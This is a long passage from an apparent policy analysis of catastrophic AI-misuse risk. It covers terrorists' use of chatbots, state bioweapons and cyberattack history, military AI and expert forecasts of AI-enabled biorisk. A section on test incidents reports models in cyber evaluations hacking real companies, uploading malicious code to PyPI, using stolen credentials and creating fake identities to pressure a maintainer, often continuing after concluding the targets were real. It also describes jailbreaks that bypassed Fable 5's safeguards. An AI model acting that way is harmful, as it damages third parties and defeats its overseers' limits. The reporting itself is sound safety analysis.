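Researchers' observations of terrorists' AI use largely fit this account. The German broadcaster DW reported that supporters of extremist groups have shared prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Boko Haram's units adopted AI faster and more systematically than Juelich had expected, but they chose well-known chatbots and used them to improve the kinds of attacks they already carried out.

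Terrorists' preference for cheap and familiar tools could also lead them to open-weight models. A small one is free to download and, once installed, works much like any other chatbot. Using it requires no account and leaves no record with a company, and the developer can't withdraw it. People can also download versions already altered not to refuse requests. CSIS counted 368,944 text-generation models on Hugging Face in May 2026. Most would presumably be of no special use to a terrorist, but a group would need only one that was good enough.

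It is hard to find an open-weight model that is both easy to run and good enough. Small models give worse answers, and few groups could afford to run Kimi K3 for long. A subscription to a closed model is still simpler for someone with no technical skills.

An organised group can overcome the technical problem more easily than a lone attacker. The foreign trainers who brought laptops to Boko Haram's camps could have installed a small open-weight model on each one and used it without an internet connection. They may have chosen not to because closed models were better and had safeguards that were fairly easy to get around. If so, the group's past choices are a poor guide to what it would do once closed models became harder to jailbreak.

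Stricter safeguards on closed models might push some terrorists towards open ones, where companies can't see what they are doing. The safeguards would still be worthwhile if the open models were less helpful or if some terrorists gave up instead of switching.

Privacy could matter as much to a terrorist as the quality of the advice. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers how future AI could increase the risk from bomb plots by making plotters more skilled or harder to detect. They could be harder to detect partly because they would need to contact fewer people for help. A plotter who asks a closed chatbot avoids a human accomplice who might talk to the police, but the company may still notice. If the plotter runs an open-weight model privately, investigators would have to rely on other clues, such as purchases of bomb-making materials.

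## The record of companies and state programmes

Terrorists and criminals mostly use AI that somebody else built. The companies and governments that build or control AI systems can also cause harm with them, on purpose or by accident. In 2026, several AI companies found that their models had broken into real organisations during tests. Governments have a much longer record, most of it from before modern AI, which includes secret biological weapons programmes and two of the most disruptive cyberattacks in history.

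### Models that broke into real companies during tests

After OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. It found that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Each test was a capture-the-flag challenge on a fictional company's network. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which built the tests.

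In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional one, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In every run, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it carried on. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

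Claude Mythos 5, which did the most elaborate damage, uploaded malicious code to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. The code was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

Anthropic first described these cases as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it had found a fourth case, from January, and concluded instead that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and would cause harm to finish a task. When researchers replayed parts of the PyPI run with stronger hints that the systems were real, Mythos 5 mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely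 harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had also hacked a company during testing, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the model had behaved much as other companies' models had, and promised a full account. Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. It guessed passwords to enter one and used login details from a public repository to enter the other two, Sabin reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). It stopped once it identified the companies as real.

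These announcements are not independent evidence of how often such accidents happen. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the later disclosures to the same flawed test that Anthropic had already described, and puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. OpenAI's case differed because its models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, whereas the other companies' models already had an open connection.

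The government testers at UK AISI had a similar accident in late July. They ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs agents acted against real people or organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm.

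Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs. UK AISI used it in 43 runs in total, so the rate was about one in five. Anthropic's first search found six such runs in 141,006 across all models. Much of this difference comes from how the tests were set up. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. Neither figure predicts how the models would behave in ordinary use.

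Nobody told the models to attack real companies, so these were accidents rather than misuse, but they still affect the comparison between open and closed systems. The tests ran without the filters that customers get, and Anthropic found that Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three attacks it first disclosed. A downloaded open-weight model can run without such filters permanently. Anthropic was also able to warn the victims because it had records, and the two organisations it reached first had not noticed the intrusions.

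### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the public and had much stronger safeguards, while only vetted defenders could use Mythos 5. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model, even if that person worked for Anthropic in the United States (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everybody.

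The US government's letter did not explain its concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and had not needed a review by other departments, S&P Global (2026) reported.

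Anthropic tested the Amazon findings on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model tested, including Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If this is right, the order kept very little from attackers that they couldn't get elsewhere. A similar order could not have recalled Kimi K2.7, which belongs to Moonshot AI's open-weight series.

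Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. The government may also have worried more about what the next jailbreak would expose than about those flaws. Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a method that defeats the safeguards broadly, although nobody had by then.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. In his letter, he noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more requests for harmless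 programming help.

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from everyone within hours, repaired its safeguards and restored access, which only the developer of a closed model can do. But in practice the government held the power to withdraw the model, and it used that power through a confidential letter to one company. The order cut off foreign defenders as well as any foreign attackers.

It is unclear whether the order was legal, and one of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that prompting a hosted model counts as an export, because the user never receives the weights. Giving a foreigner the weights probably would. However, the rules exempt software that is already widely available, so the government's legal position against an open-weight model is probably strongest before publication. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and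 Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

### Biological weapons before AI

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its own programme. Estimates of its peak staff run as high as about 60,000. Many of them worked for Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that presented itself as a civilian drug and vaccine business. The programme produced anthrax, smallpox and plague for use as weapons. No terrorist group has run a biological weapons programme of nearly this size.

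No large Soviet attack with these weapons has been confirmed, but the programme killed people by accident. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson and colleagues investigated after the Soviet Union collapsed, and showed in *Science* in 1994 that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. A smallpox outbreak that killed three people in Aralsk in 1971 may also have come from a Soviet weapons test, though researchers dispute this.

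Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill large numbers of people and repeatedly tried to do so with biological weapons between 1990 and 1995. It had money, its own laboratories and members with scientific training. It sprayed what it hoped was botulinum toxin from vehicles, with no known effect. In 1993 it spread anthrax from the roof of its building in Tokyo, but the bacteria were a harmless vaccine strain. Nobody is known to have died from these attacks, but the group's attacks with sarin, a chemical weapon, killed about 20 people.

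Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former Aum members for a 2011 Center for a New American Security study and found that the group had struggled much more with biological weapons than with chemical ones. A model that pointed out the group's mistakes might have helped it considerably, but its members would still have had to do the laboratory work. In the 2025 laboratory trial, better advice alone didn't detectably increase the number of novices who finished.

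Other cases complicate a simple contrast between capable, restrained states and reckless, incapable groups.

| Case | Who was responsible | Deaths from deliberate biological attacks | Known accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese programme in China, 1930s and 1940s | A state at war | Estimates range from thousands to hundreds of thousands | Japanese troops reportedly caught diseases their own side had spread |
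| Soviet programme, 1970s and 1980s | A state with a very large secret programme | No confirmed large attack | At least 66 deaths at Sverdlovsk |
| Iraqi programme, 1985–1991 | A state with limited resources | None known | None known |
| Rajneeshee food poisoning in Oregon, 1984 | A religious group | None, though 751 people fell ill | None known |
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1990–1995 | A wealthy religious group | None known | None known |
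| American anthrax letters, 2001 | A government scientist, according to the FBI | 5 | Postal workers were among the dead |

Japan's use of plague and other diseases as weapons in China shows that states don't always refrain from biological warfare. Japan had little reason to fear that China would retaliate in kind. Deterrence therefore explains the restraint of later programmes better than decency does, but it could fail in a war that a government expected to lose.

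The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked at a US Army laboratory, sent the 2001 anthrax letters alone, though a later National Academies review found that the scientific evidence by itself could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, one person succeeded with anthrax where Aum had failed, because a state had given him training, equipment and a dangerous strain. State programmes can therefore increase the danger from individuals as well as from governments.

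In terms of the marginal-risk formula, states have had a high chance of success (*p*) but have seldom tried (*N*). Small groups have made few serious attempts, and their chance of success has been low. A model that corrected a group's scientific mistakes would raise *p* where it has been lowest, but there have been too few attempts to estimate by how much.

### Cyberattacks that spread beyond their targets

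States have shown less restraint with cyberattacks than with biological weapons. On 12 May 2017, a program called WannaCry began encrypting files on computers around the world and demanding payment. It had no obvious target and spread by itself to any vulnerable computer it could reach. It infected more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of hospital trusts in England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

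NotPetya followed six weeks later. Officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. The attack targeted Ukraine but spread worldwide through the networks of the many foreign companies with offices there. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers. The White House later estimated the total damage at $10 billion, enough to count as a catastrophe under some definitions even without mass deaths.

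Both programs used EternalBlue, a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency had kept secret, reportedly for more than five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, and WannaCry appeared 28 days later. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many owners hadn't installed it. Secrecy had kept the tool from other attackers for years, but once it was published, anyone could use it. The same could happen with a closed model if it were stolen.

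The two attacks suggest that a state can cause worldwide damage without intending to, or without caring whether it does. The United States charged six GRU officers over NotPetya in 2020, but no country responded with military force. A government that expects only sanctions and indictments for a cyberattack has less reason to hold back than one that expects retaliation for a biological attack.

A weaker state may need little capability of its own. North Korea didn't have to discover the flaw that WannaCry exploited, because someone else had published a working tool. An open-weight model that could write such tools would offer similar help, and would remain useful after system owners fixed any particular flaw. But WannaCry's developers made mistakes that limited the damage, including one that a capable model might have caught. The program checked a web address before running, and a British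 researcher stopped most of the spread by registering that address.

### Maven and the school strike in Minab

Militaries now use AI in ordinary warfare as well. Maven, a targeting system built by the American software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps military staff choose what to attack. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is about one target every 86 seconds. Each decision may have taken longer, since many teams can work at once, but this pace leaves less time for checks than a slower campaign would.

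One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. According to press reports citing American officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September.

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, which would put a closed commercial model inside a state-controlled system. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. If he didn't know, outsiders have little chance of finding out.

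The strike shows that a state using AI can kill many civilians by mistake, and that the public may wait many months to learn why. Because the cause is disputed, the strike can't show whether AI made American targeting more or less accurate. Militaries have hit schools and hospitals because of outdated information before. The strike was also a conventional attack on a single building, so it is little evidence of whether a government would use AI to make biological weapons.

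### Military use of open-weight models

The best-known Chinese case involves an American model. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on about 100,000 military conversations, a small amount of data for the purpose. They called the result ChatBIT and intended it to process intelligence and support operational decisions. Meta said the use was unauthorised. The researchers' paper didn't establish that any unit had put ChatBIT into service.

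Chinese military buyers have since turned to domestic models. In October 2025, Reuters described about a dozen army tenders that mentioned DeepSeek, and a military vehicle from state-owned Norinco that used DeepSeek's models. Tenders show what an army wants to buy, which may differ from what it has or what works. DeepSeek is subject to Chinese law, so the army could probably have used its models even if the company had never published the weights. Publishing them may therefore have helped other countries' militaries more than China's.

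The United States uses open weights too. In November 2024, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama. The contractor Scale AI adapted it into Defense Llama, a model for planning operations and studying an adversary's weaknesses. Wired reported a year later that contractors were adapting OpenAI's gpt-oss for military customers, partly because it can run on machines with no internet connection.

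CSIS's 2024 paper *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* explains why a well-funded military might want open models when it could buy closed ones. The military can run open models on its own secure computers and retrain them on classified data. It also doesn't have to depend on one supplier to maintain a system for decades, because other contractors can work on the same weights. These are advantages in security, cost and bargaining power, and CSIS doesn't claim that open models would give the Pentagon a capability it couldn't otherwise obtain. CSIS recommended that the Pentagon start collecting data on where it uses open models, so the Pentagon may not have had a full count at the time.

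These public cases concern intelligence, planning, translation and vehicles, and none involves biological or chemical weapons. But they come from tenders and press releases, which would probably show the same uses whatever else a military was doing.

### What an open release adds for different states

A new open-weight model probably adds little to the risk of catastrophic misuse by the United States or China. Both have companies that can train leading models and scientists who already know most of what they could learn from a public model. Either government can also get a closed model from a domestic company, by contract or by pressure. The exception would be a foreign open model clearly better than anything available at home, as Llama may have been for some Chinese researchers in 2023.

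A state that can't train a leading model has more to gain from open weights. North Korea is the usual example. The US State Department judges that it has an offensive biological weapons programme, and its hackers used someone else's tool to carry out the WannaCry attack. The cost of hardware is not a serious obstacle for a government. Running Kimi K3 all year would cost about $560,000 at Hyperstack's price of $64 an hour, although sanctions might force North Korea to rent the chips through a front company.

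Such states already get some help from closed models. According to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*, Google found that government-backed hackers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had come to treat language models as "essential tools" for researching their targets. The Chinese group that Anthropic caught in 2025 also used a closed model. An open release should therefore be compared with what a state can already do through hosted models, where it risks detection, rather than with what it could do without AI.

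Open weights let a government use a model privately, keep it permanently and retrain it on secret data, none of which it can do with an ordinary account at an AI company. Privacy may matter most to a weapons programme. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that secrecy damaged past programmes because scientists couldn't freely share knowledge with one another or ask outsiders for help. A private model could answer some of the scientists' questions without revealing the programme. But much of what past programmes lacked was practical skill, and a model couldn't replace an experienced colleague in the laboratory.

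Iraq, a poorer state, built biological weapons without AI. It revived its biological programme in 1985 and, according to its declarations to United Nations inspectors, had filled more than 150 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents by early 1991. The weapons were crude and probably wouldn't have spread the agents well. An AI model might have helped Iraqi engineers improve them, which would mean a higher *D* (the harm if an attack succeeds) in the formula.

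A variation on the earlier invented example shows how the release could add more risk through weaker states than through strong ones. In that example, each strong state had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 10 million people in a given year, and the release raised that chance by 5%, adding 500 expected deaths a year. If a weaker state has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing that many, and the release makes this five times as high, the release adds 4,000 expected deaths a year, eight times as many. The strong state is still more dangerous, at 10,500 expected deaths a year against 5,000.

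Nobody knows whether a real open-weight release would raise a weak state's chance of carrying out an attack fivefold or hardly at all. That depends on whether the state lacks knowledge, which a model can supply, or materials, skilled staff and the will to attack, which a model mostly can't. Knowledge is a large part of what a state needs for cyberattacks, so open weights probably add more risk there than in biology.

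### What secrecy hides

Western governments suspected for years that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, but they badly underestimated its size until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989. The 1972 treaty banning such weapons still has no inspection system. An AI model trained for a similar programme today would need no factory or test site of its own, only chips in a data centre that might look like any other.

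Companies withhold information too, usually for commercial reasons. METR spent part of 2026 assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, with unusual access to the company. METR could share its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, and the risk might grow if rivals did speed up. However, the redactions mean that outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust.

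Some testing accidents became public faster than others. Anthropic published its first three cases within a week of finding them. Irregular says it told the relevant companies in late July, but Google confirmed its incidents only on 18 September, when The Wall Street Journal reported them. Counting announcements, like counting recorded misuse, is therefore a poor way to rank the companies.

Secrecy can also make a programme look more dangerous than it is. In 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme, but inspectors found no such weapons after the invasion. Analysts today could likewise overestimate or underestimate what a government could do with a secret model.

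## Expert forecasts and estimates of deaths

Nobody is known to have killed thousands of people with a biological weapon made with AI's help, so analysts can't calculate the risk from past attacks. Some have asked biologists, security specialists and skilled forecasters to estimate it. Others have broken an attack into steps and estimated each one.

### The 2025 survey on epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest survey of this kind, reported in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). It questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most of them with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters, people who had done well in tournaments for predicting political events.

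Each person estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then gave new estimates for 13 hypothetical advances in AI and for a world with protective measures.

| Scenario | Median expert estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| A model matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
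| The same, with protected closed models and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

Most respondents didn't expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had already done so by April 2025.

The experts would not necessarily have put the risk at 1.5% from then on. They may have assumed that a model able to pass the test would also be very good at everything else an attacker needs. Some months after o3 passed, the institute surveyed a second group, made up of different people, and their median estimate was again 0.3%. The second survey's question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which, if anything, should have raised the estimate. Passing the test evidently worried people less than the first group had expected.

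### How much of the protection came from closed weights

The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is the experts' estimate of the combined effect of several measures, so it doesn't show how much keeping models closed would help on its own. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* lists the measures. Developers of leading models would have to keep the weights closed and protect the models against jailbreaks, and companies in major economies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA would have to check their customers and orders.

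DNA screening would also hinder somebody using an open-weight model. If the experts thought screening alone would lower the risk from 1.25% to 0.5%, closing and protecting the models would remove only another 0.1 percentage points. If they thought screening would lower it only to 1.1%, these model restrictions would remove another 0.7 points. Both sets of numbers are invented, and both fit the combined result.

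Even a separate estimate for the measures on models would not isolate the effect of openness, because it would still cover both closed weights and protection against jailbreaks. Combining the two made practical sense, since filters do little on a downloaded model. But a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights needs to compare the open model with a closed one whose safeguards sometimes fail, and the experts may have pictured safeguards that worked much better than those of 2026.

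The survey therefore supports combining model protections with DNA order screening. The median expert's answers imply that closed weights could contribute at most 0.85 percentage points in that scenario, and possibly far less.

### Who predicted the laboratory trial best

The institute had a rare chance to check forecasts against a result when Active Site ran its trial of novices in a laboratory. Before seeing any results, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report these predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

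| Median prediction | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest, the biosecurity experts' median was in between, and the virologists were furthest off, although they knew the work best. They may have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. The trial's designers also overestimated how many people would finish, having planned for 40% of the model group to do so.

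One trial, in which the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, is not enough reason to replace virologists with superforecasters. Even the superforecasters expected models to double the success rate, but slightly fewer people finished with models than without them.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial results most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

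A small change seems reasonable because the trial covered only one obstacle to an attack, and the question included laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases. Better models might not affect accidents much.

Respondents also disagreed enormously, which the medians don't show. In the first round, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, which is 200 times as high. The estimates were much closer together in the second round, and Parry and colleagues see this as growing consensus. But respondents had seen one another's forecasts by then, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

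### Linking uplift to the risk of an outbreak

Parry and colleagues also asked respondents how their estimates would change if a repeat of the trial with newer models gave a different result. If 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, a fivefold uplift, the median estimate of the probability of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of novices succeeded, it rose to 1.3%.

A fivefold uplift slightly more than doubles the risk because most of the risk doesn't depend on novices' laboratory skills. If novices accounted for 0.1 percentage points of the original 0.3%, and accidents, trained scientists and states for the other 0.2, multiplying the novices' share by five would raise it to 0.5 points and the total to 0.7%. The respondents didn't say that they reasoned this way, but the same split gives 1.2% for a tenfold uplift, close to their answer of 1.3%.

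These forecasts are opinions about how uplift measured in a trial relates to risk, and no one has observed that relationship. They are still useful because forecasters gave them in advance. If most forecasters have already said that a fivefold uplift would double the risk, a developer or government can't easily dismiss that result as irrelevant when a new trial finds it.

The respondents didn't expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the model group was 7% if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

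### Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths a year

Unlike those surveys, Ryan Greenblatt estimated the number of deaths from open-weight models. His estimate of about 100,000 a year on average applies only once these models can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. In June 2025 he wasn't sure that any model could, but he thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that o3 could if someone used it as effectively as possible.

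In a brief explanation of his estimate of 100,000 deaths, he put the deaths from COVID-19 at about 30 million and thought open models at this level would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". But 0.1% of 30 million is only 30,000. To reach 100,000, the added chance has to be higher or the average pandemic has to be worse than COVID-19.

| Added chance of a pandemic each year | Average deaths per pandemic needed to reach 100,000 a year |
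|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million |
| 0.15% | 67 million |
| 0.2% | 50 million |
| 0.33% | 30 million |

Greenblatt says the distribution of harm is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases account for much of the average. With an added 0.15% chance of a pandemic, if nine out of ten pandemics killed 30 million people, the tenth would have to kill about 400 million for the expected toll to reach about 100,000. That could happen with a deliberately chosen virus, but he doesn't say how likely he thinks it is. A reader who accepts the 0.1% chance but doubts the extreme cases would get an estimate nearer 30,000 deaths.

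He valued the harm at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, based on $1 million to $10 million per life. He doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of openness would be that large, so his case for tolerating such releases depends on them helping to prevent AI takeover.

The total also assumes that nobody reacts to an attack. If governments banned further releases after a first attack, as *Open Questions On Open Weights* predicts, the yearly death toll might not grow as models improve.

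### The number of willing attackers

Greenblatt acknowledged that his estimate depends heavily on how many bioterrorists are at least slightly competent, but he didn't give a number. If each serious attempt had a 1 in 300 chance of starting a pandemic that kills 30 million people, one attempt a year would cause 100,000 expected deaths annually. One attempt a decade would cause 10,000 a year, and ten attempts a year would cause about a million.

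*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) makes this assumption explicit in a separate model. Righetti, who co-wrote the 2025 survey, considers attacks by individuals or groups of up to five who aren't acting for a state or terrorist organisation. He estimates how many people could make a virus, how many of those would try, how often an attack would start an epidemic and how many people it would kill. His threshold for an epidemic is 10,000 deaths, a tenth of the survey's.

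Righetti then supposes that AI lets another 10% of people with science degrees make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps plan attacks. Without further protective measures, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If AI also helped people find new dangerous viruses, he would expect 50,000.

He assumes that one attack in five would start an epidemic. His probabilities therefore imply about one attack every 130 years without this help from AI and one every 20 years with it. Most of the increase comes from science graduates. His model has about 20 million of them, compared with 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology. He assumes that about 0.03 per million capable graduates would try in a given year, and that AI would double this rate by making success seem more achievable.

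Nobody can measure a rate that small. If the rate were ten times higher for everyone, expected deaths would rise from 14,000 to about 140,000, more than Greenblatt's figure. If it were ten times lower, they would fall to 1,400. Righetti's 90% range for the AI scenario runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed his work gave a median of 8,000, with a range almost as wide.

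His central figure of 14,000 deaths a year is also lower than the 25,000 you get by multiplying a 1% annual chance of an epidemic by the 2.5 million deaths he assumes it would cause. The 14,000 is the median of many simulations, and the worst results would pull the mean well above it.

Righetti's scenario has no added safeguards, so it resembles an altered open-weight model more than a well-protected commercial service, though he doesn't compare open models with closed ones himself. He leaves out larger terrorist groups and states, so his figure is a low estimate of the total biological risk.

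Greenblatt understood his estimate to be similar to those of experts in the field. It is well above Righetti's central figure, though inside his range. The 2025 survey is also compatible with Greenblatt's estimate but can't confirm it, because the number of deaths the survey implies depends so much on how many people each epidemic would kill. The gap between 1.25% and 0.4% would amount to 100,000 deaths a year if each epidemic killed about 12 million people on average, but only 850 if each killed the minimum of 100,000.

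### The Belfer Center's predictions

Other researchers have tried to predict what kind of attack will come first. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), which Harvard's Belfer Center published in October, makes nine falsifiable predictions. Antonia Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members, is a co-author.

Stephen Casper described the main expectations in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026). He counts a terrorist incident as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Some AI laws use similar thresholds. An incident could meet this definition and still be hundreds of thousands of times smaller than the pandemics in Greenblatt's estimate.

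Casper expects a very large incident to involve either an open-weight model or a leading closed model with poor safeguards. An attack using a well-protected closed model would count against this prediction, as would a terrorist attack using a secret government-built model. But someone has to define "poor safeguards" beforehand. Otherwise, people could cite any attack with a closed model as proof that its safeguards were poor, and the prediction could hardly fail.

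A reasonable test would be to have outside testers grade the safeguards of every leading closed model now, then check the grades against whatever model an attacker eventually uses. A correct prediction still wouldn't show that open-weight models are more dangerous than closed ones, because the prediction covers both.

He also expects the harm to come through biology, chemistry or cyberattacks, which companies and government institutes already test for. A bombing planned with AI that killed 60 people would be a counterexample, and such an attack seems quite possible given the low threshold and the reports that Boko Haram used chatbots to improve its explosives.

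The predictions are about terrorism, so they leave out most of what a state might do. NotPetya caused damage far above the threshold, but a similar attack using AI wouldn't settle any of the predictions, because it would be a state operation.

### How far to trust these judgements

Forecasters have so far erred in both directions about AI and biology. They expected models to take years longer than they did to match virologists on a written test, then overestimated how much models would help novices in a laboratory trial. Raising every estimate to correct for the first mistake would have made the forecasts for the trial less accurate.

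Terrorism experts have a discouraging forecasting record too. Righetti cites a 2005 survey for Senator Richard Lugar in which experts saw a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Hummel, 2026) describes hype after September 11, while terrorists only experimented with crude weapons that killed few people. One outcome can't prove a 50% forecast wrong, and a crude attack might have counted under the survey's question. Still, the attacks that happened were much less deadly than the ones governments had prepared for.

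Forecasters have little chance to learn from their mistakes when events are rare. If the yearly risk of a large epidemic is 0.3%, the chance of ten years passing without one is 97%. If the risk is five times as high, the chance is still 86%. Ten years without a large epidemic would therefore be only slight evidence for the lower estimate.

Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. Righetti helped to write the 2025 survey and used forecasting data in his own model. Bridget Williams, the survey's lead author, helped to organise the review of his model and co-wrote the follow-up on the laboratory trial. These links are not improper, but they mean that the similar results support one another less than results from three unconnected studies would. Experts without such links can reach very different answers. Righetti notes that the analysts Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models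 of nuclear terrorism and came to opposite views of the danger.

Some decisions can be made even with a very uncertain estimate. Righetti values 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million a life. At that value, a DNA screening programme costing $1 billion a year would pay for itself if it prevented 120 deaths a year, a tenth of the lowest figure in his range for the AI scenario. Whether to keep all strong models closed is a harder decision, because the losses to research, competition and privacy could be far larger, and the benefit depends on how well closed models' safeguards work.

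### Forecasts that cover more than one source

No published survey appears to have asked the same forecasters about the risk from open-weight, closed and state-controlled systems separately. The closest is a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026 and reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put it at 70% and the public at 35%.

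Forecasters most often expected such an event to result from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next. Deliberate human weaponisation of AI and transport accidents ranked lower.

This ranking is useful because the debate concentrates on terrorists with downloaded models, while the forecasters thought military systems were a likelier source of a major event. But it ranks causes by how likely they are to pass a fairly low threshold, and doesn't measure which would kill the most people. A single mistaken air strike could pass the threshold, while a pandemic would be far less likely but could kill a million times as many people.

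The categories also cut across the distinction between open and closed, since a cyberattack or a military system could involve either kind of model.

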